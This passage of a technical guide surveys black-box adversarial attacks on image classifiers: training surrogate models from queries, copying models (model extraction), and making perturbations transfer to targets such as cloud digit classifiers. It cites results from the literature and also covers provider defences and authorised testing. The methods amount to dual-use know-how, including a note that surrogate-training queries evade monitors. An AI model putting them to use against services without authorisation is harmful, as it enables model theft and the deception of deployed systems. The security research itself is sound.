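They used FGSM with ε = 0.3 to perturb 10,000 test images against each surrogate. MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the images perturbed against the first surrogate and 78.72% of those perturbed against the second. The second surrogate was 14 percentage points less accurate than the first, but its transfer rate was less than 6 points lower. As ε rose, the classifier labelled most of the perturbed digits as 4 or 8, much as universal perturbations push images towards a few dominant labels.

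Accuracy also had little connection to transfer in a test on traffic signs with 43 labels. The transfer rates of three surrogates ranged from 64.24% to 69.03% at ε = 0.3, and the surrogate with 60.12% accuracy transferred about as well as the two with 71.42%, or better. The target ran on the researchers' own machine.

They also had Amazon and Google train digit classifiers and attacked each with two kinds of surrogate, a neural network and logistic regression. The table gives transfer rates for FGSM at ε = 0.3. For the row with 2,000 queries, they used the sign reversals and a sampling method described below.

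| Queries | Amazon, network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Amazon's documentation indicated that its classifier was a logistic regression, which would explain why a surrogate of the same kind did so well with only 800 queries.

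These rates are high for so few queries, but all three online targets were small digit classifiers with accuracies between 92% and 95%. The rates also include images that the targets mislabelled without any perturbation. The perturbations came from FGSM, so the rates don't show how well BIM would transfer. The limit of ε = 0.3 is about 77 on the 0–255 scale, almost ten times the limit of 8 common for photographs. In a test on a local digit network, the transfer rate fell from 85.22% at ε = 0.5 to 22.35% at ε = 0.25.

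### From 102,400 queries to 3,600

If the tester stores the labels, only the new images in each round require queries, so the total number of queries equals the size of the final set. With n starting images and ρ rounds, that size is n · 2^ρ. A set of 100 images grows to 800 after three rounds, 6,400 after six and 102,400 after ten.

Papernot and colleagues slowed this growth with reservoir sampling, which picks a fixed number of items at random from a list of any length, giving each the same chance. The set doubles for the first σ rounds, and after that the program makes copies of only κ images per round. The total is then

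n · 2^σ + κ · (ρ − σ).

With n = 100, σ = 3, κ = 400 and ten rounds, this comes to 800 + 2,800 = 3,600 queries, about 28 times fewer than before. The surrogate gets slightly worse. In the test with sign reversals, its agreement with the digit network fell from 89.28% to 82.90%, still above the original method's 78.01%.

### Choosing an architecture

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) identifies two basic problems in training a surrogate: designing a suitable architecture and collecting the training data efficiently. Papernot and colleagues found that the architecture had a limited effect on transfer. They compared nine surrogates for a local digit classifier at ε = 0.4. The surrogate with the target's architecture had a transfer rate of 75.74%. Five others with convolutional layers, which varied in the number and size of their layers, scored between 61%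 and 66%. The three without convolutional layers scored between 43% and 54%. The details of the architecture therefore matter little if its general type suits the task, but the wrong type can reduce transfer considerably.

A surrogate can also be too large for the available data. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) tested 180 ways of training a surrogate on each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, using only labels. With 1,000 queries, a ResNet-18 surrogate agreed with a ResNet-34 target on 82.50% of test images, while a surrogate with the target's own, larger architecture agreed on 78.74%. With 45,000 queries, the two surrogates' agreement rates were practically equal. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber recommend matching the surrogate to the amount and difficulty of the training data instead of to the target's size.

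### Training on labels or on probabilities

The training loss depends on what the target returns. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *DaST*, describe one loss for each case. If the target returns only a label t, the surrogate can minimise the usual loss, with t in place of the correct label:

−log Fₜ(x).

If the target returns its probabilities T(x), the surrogate can minimise the Euclidean distance between the two lists:

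‖F(x) − T(x)‖.

For example, suppose the target's probabilities for three labels are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the surrogate's are (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). The label loss is 0.69 and the distance between the two sets of probabilities is about 0.37. If the surrogate's probabilities change to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the distance falls to about 0.14, because the surrogate now ranks the second label correctly. The label loss stays at 0.69 because it depends only on the probability of the first label. The target's probabilities therefore contain information about nearby boundaries that its label alone does not.

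Training on the target's probabilities usually produces a better surrogate than training on its labels alone. Oliynyk and colleagues surveyed 44 papers on copying image classifiers, and every paper that compared the two found this. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that an attacker can still copy a model from labels alone by using more queries.

The advantage of training on probabilities rather than labels may disappear if the query images poorly match the target's task. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a test in which the target classified medical images but the surrogate was trained on other image collections. The surrogate reached an accuracy of 40.15% when trained on the target's labels and 37.06% when trained on its probabilities.

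### Surrogates without real images

Papernot's procedure requires a small starting set. DaST, short for data-free substitute training, uses none. Instead, a second network called a generator turns random numbers into images to send to the target. Training repeats three steps:

1. The generator makes a batch of images, and the target returns its labels or probabilities.
2. The program adjusts the surrogate to match the target on this batch.
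3. The program adjusts the generator to produce images on which the surrogate and the target disagree.

A generator trained only for disagreement might produce images for just a few labels. Zhou and colleagues gave their generator a separate branch for each label and added a loss term that favours images matching their branch's label. They compute this term's gradient on the surrogate, because computing it on the target would require the target's parameters.

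Zhou and colleagues attacked two local classifiers and a digit classifier on Microsoft's Azure service. The table gives the success rates of untargeted BIM on images that the target had classified correctly. For comparison, it includes surrogates trained on real images from the same collections.

| Target | Real training images | DaST with probabilities | DaST with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local digit network | 85.70% | 96.36% | 64.61% |
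| Local CIFAR-10 network | 59.18% | 59.71% | 28.42% |
| Azure digit classifier | 66.25% | 96.42% | 98.35% |

On CIFAR-10, the surrogate trained on probabilities was only 25.15% accurate, where guessing would give 10%. BIM attacks still transferred from it about as well as from the surrogate trained on real images. This supports the view that accuracy is secondary, but the result depended heavily on the surrogate's architecture. Against a VGG-16 target, the success rate was 93.13% with the closely related VGG-13 as the surrogate but only 31.70% with ResNet-18. On Azure, training the surrogate on labels worked better than training it on probabilities, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a very simple target.

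The main drawback of DaST is the number of queries it needs. On Azure, its success rate levelled off after about 2 million queries with probabilities and 20 million with labels. In the same comparison, a method that searches directly on the target using only labels succeeded on every image at similar distortion, averaging 671 queries per image. Training a surrogate using DaST with labels therefore saves queries only if the tester attacks more than about 30,000 images.

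### Images from diffusion models

Recent work replaces the trained generator with a public diffusion model, which produces realistic pictures from a text prompt. *Attackers Can Do Better* compared these generated pictures with real ones. The table shows how often a ResNet-18 surrogate agreed with a ResNet-34 target on CIFAR-10 test images. CINIC-10 is a related collection of photographs.

| Queries | CIFAR-10 images | CINIC-10 images | Diffusion images |
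|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.50% | 71.49% | 66.32% |
| 10,000 | 91.01% | 84.69% | 73.40% |
| 45,000 | 93.40% | 89.64% | 77.28% |

Images from the target's own collection worked best at every query budget, and synthetic images worked worst. Active learning, which uses the current surrogate to decide which images to send next, raised the figure for 10,000 diffusion images from 73.40% to 78.55%. This took far fewer queries than the millions used in earlier data-free work, but the surrogate had already been trained on ImageNet, an advantage that the query count does not reflect.

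Testing on synthetic images can also overstate how well the surrogate matches the target. With 10,000 diffusion images, the surrogate agreed with the target on 92.38% of other diffusion images but on 73.40% of real ones. With CINIC-10, the tester's own images understated the match, since the surrogate did better on CIFAR-10 images. A tester should therefore measure agreement on images like those the target receives in use, and include these checks in the query count.

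Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, relied even more on the diffusion model. Before querying the target, they produced 200,000 images for each collection with prompts such as "a photo of a church" and trained a surrogate to recognise the class named in each prompt. They then sent some of the images to the target, once each, and trained the surrogate further on the returned labels.

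On CIFAR-10, the surrogate was 80.6% accurate before the first query, about 81.5% accurate with 5,000 queries, and 87.86% accurate with 200,000. A small query budget therefore added very little to what the surrogate had learned from the prompts. The older methods in the comparison scored barely above guessing with 5,000 queries, but most were designed for budgets in the millions.

Shi and colleagues also tested transfer with 150,000 label queries and a perturbation limit of 8/255. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10 for untargeted BIM:

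| Surrogate training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues' method | 10.76% |
| DaST | 11.94% |
| TEBA, a data-free method from 2022 | 55.43% |
| Shi and colleagues' method | 70.79% |

The researchers ran the older methods themselves, so the people who developed those methods might have got better results. Even so, the 10.76% rate is a useful contrast to the rates above 80% on digits. The images here are small colour photographs, and the perturbation limit is about a tenth of the 0.3 used in 2016. With the new surrogate, FGSM succeeded on 63.54% of images, about 7 points below BIM. It is hard to explain why targeted BIM succeeded 70.72% of the time, almost as often as untargeted BIM, because reaching a chosen label is normally harder.

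During training on the synthetic images, the surrogate's accuracy kept rising, but its attack success rate rose only for about the first five passes through the data and then slowly fell. The most accurate version may therefore not be the best one for attacks. Shi and colleagues recommend stopping training early if the surrogate will be used for that purpose.

### Copying a model for its own sake

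Much recent work on surrogates belongs to research on model extraction, also called model stealing, where the goal is often the copy itself, which could be used to offer a rival service, for example. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers on copying image classifiers and distinguishes three measures of success. Accuracy is how often the surrogate is right. Fidelity is how often it agrees with the target, including on the target's mistakes. Transferability is how often a perturbation that fools the surrogate also fools the target.

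High fidelity on ordinary images doesn't guarantee high transferability. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, a surrogate could match over 90% of the target's labels, but perturbations computed with DeepFool transferred only 0% to 16% of the time across the experiments. Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that the perturbations were too small. DeepFool stops just past the surrogate's boundary, so the attack fails if the target's boundary is even slightly further away. BIM can continue past the surrogate's boundary until it reaches the perturbation limit.

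A surrogate with high overall fidelity can also differ from its target on most inputs of a particular kind. One surrogate gave the same label as its target on 98.44% of the images the target had classified correctly, but on only 21.13% of those it had misclassified. Its overall fidelity was still 93.50% because the target misclassified few images.

Transfer rates in this literature are hard to compare. Of the papers Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, the twelve that report how they measured transfer used perturbation limits from 0.01 to 0.9, and many used only FGSM.

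Some extraction attacks try to recover the target's parameters instead of training a network to imitate it. Papernot and colleagues report that an early attack on a network with 2,225 parameters took 108,200 queries. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) recovered networks from labels alone, with over 98% agreement. These networks had four or six hidden layers of only 16 units each and classified digits or small pictures of clothing. Testers of modern photograph classifiers still have to train an imitation.

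### More labels and larger images

The starting set grows with the number of labels. At ten images per label, a classifier with 1,000 labels needs 10,000 starting images, and six doublings would bring the total to 640,000 queries. Reservoir sampling slows the later growth but doesn't shrink the starting set. Papernot and colleagues began with 500 or 1,000 images for traffic signs, compared with 100 or 150 for digits, because the sign images had about four times as many input values.

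Shi and colleagues' tests with labels also suggest that targets with more labels are harder to copy:

| Collection | Labels | Queries | Target's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 93.92% | 81.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 150,000 | 79.89% | 60.51% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 200,000 | 64.55% | 45.97% |

CIFAR-100 has ten times as many labels as CIFAR-10, and its surrogate fell further behind its target despite 30 times as many queries. Image size can't explain this difference because both datasets have images of the same size. The researchers chose the query budgets in advance, so these figures are not the minimum number of queries required.

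There is less direct evidence about image size. Papernot and colleagues concluded from their experiments that larger inputs and more complex targets require more queries, but they did not vary image size separately. Later research has mostly used easier datasets. Of the 47 papers in the 2025 review, 45 used CIFAR-10, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, and only eight used CIFAR-100. Attacks with real images typically took up to 50,000 queries, while those with artificial images usually took millions. Neither figure is reliable for planning a test on a classifier with 1,000 labels and full-size photographs.

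### What providers can do to limit copying

A provider can return only the top label instead of all the probabilities. On Azure, DaST needed ten times as many queries with only labels, but the surrogate trained on labels was slightly better for attacks.

A cap on queries works best against methods that require millions of them. The cap would have to be very low to stop the attack on the digit classifiers, which worked with 800. An attacker can also spread queries over several accounts, as Papernot and colleagues pointed out in 2016. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes copying a model through multiple accounts as a threat that providers still face.

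Queries used to train a surrogate are harder to detect than those of a direct search, which sends the target many slightly different copies of the same image. A surrogate can learn from ordinary photographs or diffusion images, each sent once. *Attackers Can Do Better* points out that a monitor strict enough to flag these queries would also flag legitimate customers. Papernot's procedure may be easier to notice, since it can produce 63 altered versions of each starting image in six rounds.

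Adding noise to the probabilities can mislead a surrogate without changing the top label, but it has no effect on an attacker who uses only labels. Changing the labels makes the service worse for everyone. Oliynyk and colleagues tested two defences that changed about 1% of labels, and the surrogate's performance usually fell by no more than 1%. Watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's behaviour, can help an owner prove that someone copied the model, but they don't prevent copying.

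In an authorised test, the provider can lift the query cap and switch off any noise for the tester's account. The tester can then run the test with and without these measures to find out how much of the protection comes from the classifier itself.

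## Making perturbations that transfer from surrogate to target

A perturbation computed on a surrogate transfers if it also makes the target output a wrong label. Transfer depends on how similarly the two models respond to small input changes and on how much the attack relies on details specific to the surrogate.

### Transfer between two linear classifiers

Suppose the target is a linear classifier with weights (3, −2, 1, 0.5) that assigns one label to positive scores and another to negative scores. The tester can't see these weights but has a surrogate with weights (2, −1, −0.5, 1). To raise the score within a maximum-norm limit ε, the tester increases each input value by ε where the surrogate's weight is positive and decreases it by ε where the weight is negative.

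| Target's weight | Surrogate's weight | Change using target | Effect on target | Change using surrogate | Effect on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | +ε | +3ε | +ε | +3ε |
| −2 | −1 | −ε | +2ε | −ε | +2ε |
| 1 | −0.5 | +ε | +ε | −ε | −ε |
| 0.5 | 1 | +ε | +0.5ε | +ε | +0.5ε |
| Total | | | 6.5ε | | 4.5ε |

The surrogate's perturbation raises the target's score by 4.5ε, which is 69% of the increase the tester could get with the target's own weights. Errors in the size of a weight make no difference, because the method uses only the signs. For example, the surrogate's fourth weight is twice the target's, but the change to that input is the same. The surrogate's third weight has the wrong sign, so the change to that input lowers the target's score by ε instead of raising it by ε, and the total is 2ε less than with the correct sign.

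In general, the perturbation keeps a fraction 1 − 2d of its full effect, where d is the fraction of the target's total absolute weight that falls on inputs where the two models' signs differ. In the example, d is 1/6.5, or about 15%. If d were above 50%, the perturbation would move the score the wrong way.

An attack with a weaker effect can still succeed, since the score only has to cross zero. If an input has a score of −2, the tester needs ε above 0.31 with the target's weights and above 0.44 with the surrogate's. A limit of 0.5 is enough for both, while at 0.35 only the white-box attack works. This is why a perturbation that stops just past the surrogate's boundary, like DeepFool's, rarely transfers.

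### Gradient signs in deep networks

In a deep network, the entries of the input gradient replace the weights, and the same formula holds approximately for small perturbations. However, the gradient differs from image to image.

Even weak agreement between the surrogate's and target's gradients can be useful when each input has many values. Suppose all entries of the target's gradient have the same size and the surrogate has the right sign for 55% of them. The perturbation then has 10% of the white-box effect. For an image with 150,528 values, random signs would typically have about 1/388 of the white-box effect, so the surrogate's perturbation is about 39 times as effective as random noise. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that a surrogate's gradient can save queries even when it is almost at right angles to the target's.

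The researchers who attacked MetaMind's digit classifier also tested whether the surrogate's and target's gradients have the same sign more often than chance would predict. They reused the local target and the nine surrogates from their comparison of architectures. For each pixel, they counted how many of 10,000 test images gave a positive gradient for the surrogate, for the target, and for both. If the gradients were unrelated and each was positive half the time, both would be positive on about 25% of the images.

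They combined the deviations from this expectation into a chi-squared statistic, which grows as the two sets of signs depart from independence. The statistic was between 61,403 and 88,813 for the surrogates, compared with 596 for two random sets of signs. The signs agreed most near the centre of the image, where the digits are, and agreed more as the surrogate learned from more of the target's labels.

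The gradients were therefore clearly related, but the statistic is a poor way to choose a surrogate. The surrogate with the lowest value had the highest transfer rate (75.74%), while the one with the highest value reached only 61.17%. One possible reason is that the statistic doesn't measure the size of the gradient. A wrong sign weakens a transferred perturbation more on a pixel that strongly affects the loss than on one that hardly affects it.

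### How BIM overfits the surrogate

A surrogate's gradient depends partly on features that other models also use, such as an object's outline, and partly on details of the surrogate's own parameters. Each extra step of BIM fits the perturbation more closely to the surrogate, including to details that the target doesn't share.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) found that multi-step attacks on ImageNet classifiers were somewhat less transferable than single-step ones, and concluded that single-step attacks were the best choice in black-box settings. Later results don't always agree. For example, BIM transferred about 7 percentage points more often than FGSM with the surrogate that Shi and colleagues trained using diffusion images. BIM's higher loss on the surrogate can outweigh its overfitting to that model, so a tester should try both.

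Extra steps are much less useful for transfer than for white-box tests. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, ran PGD on a ResNet-50 surrogate and tested the images on ten other ImageNet classifiers. The average success rate was 13.4% with 10 steps, 14.1% with 20 and 13.7% with 40.

An attack can also be stronger than another on the surrogate but weaker on the target. Liu and colleagues show this for semantic segmentation of street scenes, in which a network labels every pixel. They measured the overlap between the predicted and correct regions, so a lower score means a stronger attack. The surrogate was a DeepLabV3 network with 50 layers in its main part, and the targets were a 101-layer version and a transformer called Segformer.

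| Attack | Score on surrogate | Score on 101-layer version | Score on Segformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 80.2 | 76.5 |
| CosPGD, designed for segmentation | 0.6 | 20.3 | 41.8 |
| PGD | 0.8 | 15.0 | 41.0 |
| BIM with momentum | 1.0 | 9.6 | 33.0 |

CosPGD was the most damaging of these attacks on the surrogate and the least damaging on both targets. This pattern didn't hold for every attack tested. SegPGD, also designed for segmentation, did slightly worse than momentum on the surrogate and much worse on both targets.

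AutoAttack, the standard white-box test, also transfers relatively poorly. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) compared it with eight attacks designed for transfer. With ordinary ImageNet networks as both surrogates and targets, AutoAttack ranked seventh of the nine, causing errors on 51.2% of images compared with 71.1% for the best attack. Part of the difference may arise because AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails on the surrogate.

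### Adding momentum

Momentum adds the gradients from earlier steps to the current one, so that a single unusual gradient has less influence. The modified version of BIM is

mₖ₊₁ = μ · mₖ + ∇J(Xₖ, y) / ‖∇J(Xₖ, y)‖₁

Xₖ₊₁ = Clip( Xₖ + α · sign(mₖ₊₁) ).

Here m starts at zero, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing by this sum gives each step's gradient the same total size. The factor μ controls how quickly old gradients fade. With μ = 0, the method is ordinary BIM, and with μ = 1, old gradients don't fade.

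For example, suppose an input has two values and the scaled gradients at three steps are (0.7, 0.3), (0.8, −0.2) and (0.7, 0.3). Ordinary BIM moves the second value up, down and up again. With μ = 1, the accumulated gradients are (0.7, 0.3), (1.5, 0.1) and (2.2, 0.4), so the second value moves up at all three steps. The method follows the direction that persists across steps, which is more likely to reflect something other models share.

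Momentum requires no extra gradient computations. When Liu and colleagues tested it with a ResNet-50 surrogate, it raised the average success rate on the ten targets from 13% to 21%.

### Transforming the image at each step

Another way to reduce overfitting is to change the image at random before computing its gradient. With a random transformation T, such as slight resizing followed by padding, the update becomes

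Xₖ₊₁ = Clip( Xₖ + α · sign( ∇J(T(Xₖ), y) ) ).

The program draws a new transformation at each step and computes the gradient with respect to Xₖ, the image before the transformation, so the transformation must have usable derivatives. A pattern that works only at exact pixel positions no longer raises the loss after the image shifts, so later steps don't reinforce it. For a universal perturbation, the program adds the current perturbation to each image in the batch before transforming it.

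The table shows success rates from the same ResNet-50 surrogate, averaged from the results that Liu and colleagues report for each target. The adversarially trained targets come from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which trained networks on perturbations computed on other models to make the networks more robust to transferred attacks.

| Change to the attack | Four ordinary convolutional targets | Three adversarially trained targets | Three transformers | All ten |
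|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PGD) | 20% | 8% | 9% | 13% |
| Shifted images | 22% | 9% | 9% | 14% |
| Scaled pixel values | 26% | 11% | 12% | 17% |
| Momentum | 31% | 13% | 15% | 21% |
| Random resizing and padding | 42% | 19% | 17% | 28% |

Random resizing and padding roughly doubled the average success rate, while shifting the images hardly helped. Momentum and random resizing also work well together. In a separate comparison by Liu and colleagues, this combination had a 40% success rate on the same ten targets, with 56% on the ordinary convolutional networks and 28% on the transformers.

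### Using several surrogates

A perturbation that fools several surrogates is less likely to depend on the details of any one of them. The simplest method averages the surrogates' gradients at every step and then takes the sign of the average.

In the linear example, suppose the tester also has a second surrogate with weights (1, −3, 1.5, −0.5). Its fourth weight has the wrong sign, and a perturbation based on it alone would raise the target's score by 5.5ε. The average of the two surrogates' weights is (1.5, −2, 0.5, 0.25). All four signs match the target's, so a perturbation based on the average has the full effect of 6.5ε. Averaging works here because the surrogates have the wrong sign on different weights; if both had the wrong sign on the third weight, their average would too.

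A surrogate with larger gradients can dominate an equally weighted average. Multiplying all of the first surrogate's weights by ten changes none of its labels, but the average gradient becomes (10.5, −6.5, −1.75, 4.75). This has the same signs as the first surrogate's gradient alone, so the effect on the target falls back to 4.5ε. Dividing each surrogate's gradient by the sum of its absolute values before averaging, as the momentum formula does at each step, restores the effect to 6.5ε.

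The loss can cause a similar imbalance when the tester computes a UAP. In logistic regression with the usual loss, the gradient is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct label. Suppose the perturbation so far has reduced this probability to 1% on one surrogate but left it at 99% on the other. The factors are then 0.99 and 0.01, so the average gradient comes almost entirely from the surrogate that the perturbation already fools. Further steps may keep improving the UAP against that surrogate but make little progress on the other.

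Shafahi and colleagues cap each image's loss. Applying the cap to each surrogate separately can help, because once an image's loss on one surrogate exceeds the cap, only the other still contributes a gradient for that image. The tester could also give more weight to surrogates with a low fooling rate. The tester should record the fooling rate on each surrogate, since the average can be high even when the perturbation fails completely on one of them.

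An ensemble also needs varied architectures. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested CleanSheet, an earlier method that computes a targeted UAP on several small convolutional networks. On ImageNet, its perturbation caused ResNet targets to assign the chosen label to 63.0% of images and MobileNet targets to 65.2%. The rate was only 24.7% on ViT and 27.6% on Swin, two kinds of transformer that its ensemble did not include.

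### The bilevel method of 2026

The changes described so far leave the surrogate's parameters fixed and begin the search at the original image or a random point near it. BMAT, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, adjusts the parameters and learns the starting point:

1. Begin with a starting perturbation δ and the surrogate's original parameters.
2. Take several small steps. Each step changes the perturbation to raise the surrogate's loss, and changes the parameters to lower the loss on both the perturbed and the clean image.
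3. Measure the loss that the resulting perturbation causes on a second model, and change δ so that the next search ends with a higher loss there.
4. Repeat the first three steps for a few rounds, then run an ordinary attack such as PGD from the final δ.

The second step resembles the method of Zhang and colleagues for universal perturbations, which also adjusts the network against the perturbation while computing it. The third step makes the method bilevel because it optimises the starting point of another optimisation. The program estimates how the search's end point depends on δ without tracing the gradient back through every step, which would take a lot of memory.

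With 40 steps in total, the method raised PGD's average success rate on the ten targets from 13.7% to 18.6%, an improvement of just under 5 percentage points. Liu and colleagues report this as a gain of 41.45% because they compute the relative gain for each target and average the results.

The method can also build on momentum and random resizing:

| Attack from ResNet-50 | Convolutional targets | Transformers | All ten targets | Time |
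|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum and random resizing | 56.0% | 27.6% | 39.5% | 0.35 s |
| With BMAT, fast version, one surrogate | 66.8% | 28.1% | 46.5% | 1.49 s |
| With BMAT, full version, one surrogate | 68.6% | 30.7% | 49.3% | 1.62 s |
| With BMAT and Inception v3 as second model | 65.7% | 32.4% | 49.4% | 1.56 s |

In the rows with one surrogate, the second model consists of randomly varied copies of ResNet-50. The full version also keeps adjusting the surrogate during the final attack. Using Inception v3 as the second model hardly changed the overall average, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on access to another network. The gain on transformers was small, and BMAT took more than four times as long. A tester with limited time should start with momentum and random resizing, which account for most of the improvement over plain PGD.

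BMAT perturbs each image separately. These results therefore don't show how much the same procedure would improve a universal perturbation.

### Choosing a surrogate

A surrogate with an architecture close to the target's is usually a good choice, as the transfer between VGG-19 and VGG-16 showed. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) also found strong transfer between smaller and larger versions of the same network, such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201. But in a black-box test, the tester may not know the target's architecture.

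The surrogate's training also affects transfer. Awad and colleagues found that adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images, makes the network a better surrogate, even though it is harder to attack. Fenaux and colleagues found that the effect depends on the target, but their "defended" models came from RobustBench, which includes several kinds of defence.

| | Awad and colleagues | Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet |
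|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | Four architectures, each with ordinary and adversarial training | Eight ordinary and three defended networks |
| Targets | Eight architectures, each with ordinary and adversarial training | 68 ordinary and 17 defended networks |
| Attack | Momentum with integrated gradients | Nine attacks |
| Attack's limit, on the 0–255 scale | 16 | 4 |
| Test images | 2,000 | 5,000 |

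Integrated gradients average the gradients at 20 versions of an image, from nearly black to full brightness, instead of using only the gradient at the original image. The attack multiplies each entry of this average by the corresponding pixel's value and then adds momentum. The attack took about seven times as long as 20-step PGD.

Awad and colleagues report the target's accuracy on perturbed images, while Fenaux and colleagues report its error rate, so the next table gives error rates for both. Among the defended surrogates of Fenaux and colleagues, the table uses the one with median robustness, averaged over the nine attacks.

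| Surrogate | Target | Awad and colleagues | Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 67.1% | 57.4% |
| Adversarially trained or defended | Ordinary | 73.4% | 32.4% |
| Ordinary | Adversarially trained or defended | 51.9% | 30.0% |
| Adversarially trained or defended | Adversarially trained or defended | 86.8% | 32.6% |

In both experiments, attacks on defended targets worked better with a defended surrogate. The difference was small in the second experiment, where the defended targets already mislabelled 28.3% of the clean images. Ordinary surrogates raised this by 1.7 percentage points on average, and the median defended surrogate raised it by 4.2. The difference was larger for some attacks. With VNI-FGSM, a momentum-based attack, errors on CIFAR-10 rose by 3.4 points with an ordinary surrogate and 17.2 points with the median defended one.

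The experiments disagree about ordinary targets. Adversarially trained surrogates were slightly better in the first and far worse in the second.

#### Why the results differ

The surrogates' robustness is one likely reason. Awad and colleagues trained theirs at a limit of only 2 and attacked at 16. PGD at a limit of 5 already reduced most of their adversarially trained networks to below 13% accuracy. RobustBench measures its ImageNet models at a limit of 4, which Fenaux and colleagues also used for their attacks. An attack that can hardly change a surrogate's output may also produce a perturbation that has little effect on other models.

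A result for LGV, one of the nine attacks, fits this explanation. LGV continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate before attacking it, which Fenaux and colleagues suspect makes it less robust. With the median defended surrogate on CIFAR-10, LGV made ordinary targets misclassify 91.9% of images, while none of the other eight attacks exceeded 30%. But neither experiment varied only the surrogate's training limit, so the different attacks, limits and networks could also explain much of the disagreement.

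Awad and colleagues attribute their result to the features the networks use. For a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feather texture and background. Perturbations that disrupt an object's shape could plausibly affect more models. But the comparison shows only a few images, so it illustrates the explanation but doesn't test it.

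#### Robustness among defended surrogates

Fenaux and colleagues also examined whether more robust surrogates transfer better. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under white-box AutoAttack and picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking. They ran all nine attacks on these ten surrogates and tested the resulting perturbations on the other defended models. For each attack, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and its transfer was between −0.5 and 0.5, and they concluded that robustness was not an important factor.

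With only ten surrogates, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily miss a moderate relationship. The test also included only defended surrogates and defended targets, so it doesn't contradict the finding that adversarial training changes how well a surrogate works.

#### When the target's training is unknown

A tester who doesn't know whether the target is defended can compare the expected error rates. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, an ordinary surrogate caused errors on 58.2% of images for ordinary targets and 30.0% for defended ones. The median defended surrogate caused errors on 34.8% and 36.4%. If q is the probability that the target is defended, the ordinary surrogate has the higher expected error rate when

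58.2(1 − q) + 30.0q > 34.8(1 − q) + 36.4q,

which holds for q below about 78%. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding threshold is about 80%. An ordinary surrogate is therefore the better single choice unless the target is probably defended.

Fenaux and colleagues model this as a game in which the attacker chooses between a defended and an undefended surrogate, the target's owner makes the same choice for the target, and each side picks the best strategy against the other. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the attacker should use a defended surrogate about 95% of the time. The owner would lose only 0.34 percentage points by revealing whether the model is defended. In an authorised test, it is simpler to try perturbations from both kinds of surrogate, which takes one more query per image.

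Older evidence can overstate how well ordinary surrogates work. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* found that perturbations from an undefended model often transferred to an adversarially trained one. But this result was for networks trained on single-step perturbations, and such networks can learn to resist FGSM without becoming robust to stronger attacks.

### CLIP as the only surrogate

Most transfer experiments use a surrogate trained on the same images as the target. Xu and colleagues tried to avoid this by using CLIP, a public model trained on image–text pairs. CLIP converts images and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar when an image and a text match. It can classify an image without further training by comparing the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a hen" and choosing the closest.

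UnivIntruder computes a targeted universal perturbation. The tester has to know the names of the target's labels but needs none of its training images and sends it no queries. The ImageNet test used photographs from a larger collection, excluding every class covered by ImageNet's 1,000 labels. However, CLIP, the surrogate model, learned from around two billion image–text pairs, so it may well have seen pictures similar to ImageNet's during training.

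The method adds the current perturbation to a batch of photographs, applies random transformations, and compares two directions in CLIP's embedding space. The image direction is the embedding of the perturbed image minus that of the clean image. The text direction is the embedding of the chosen label minus that of the photograph's own label. The loss is lower when the image direction is close to this text direction and far from those for all other labels. Subtracting the clean image's embedding helps cancel peculiarities of the photographs, such as a blue tint shared by the whole collection.

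The transformations include small rotations, shifts, scale changes and horizontal flips. The program also covers three random rectangles in each image, so that the perturbation can't depend on one small area. It repeats this for 5,000 batches, clipping the perturbation to the limit each time. It updates the perturbation with the Adam optimiser, whereas BIM uses gradient signs.

#### Results on ImageNet

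With pixel changes limited to 32 on the 0–255 scale, the perturbation caused networks to assign the chosen label to 69.7% of images, averaged over seven families of networks. The table compares it with C-GNC, an earlier method that trains a network to generate perturbations.

| Target family | UnivIntruder with CLIP | C-GNC with ResNet-50 | C-GNC with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 77.2% | 80.9% | 22.1% |
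| VGG | 65.8% | 80.8% | 33.9% |
| MobileNet | 85.1% | 85.0% | 14.3% |
| ShuffleNet | 75.4% | 56.9% | 10.5% |
| DenseNet | 80.1% | 88.4% | 45.3% |
| ViT | 63.4% | 27.5% | 60.7% |
| Swin | 40.8% | 49.1% | 10.7% |
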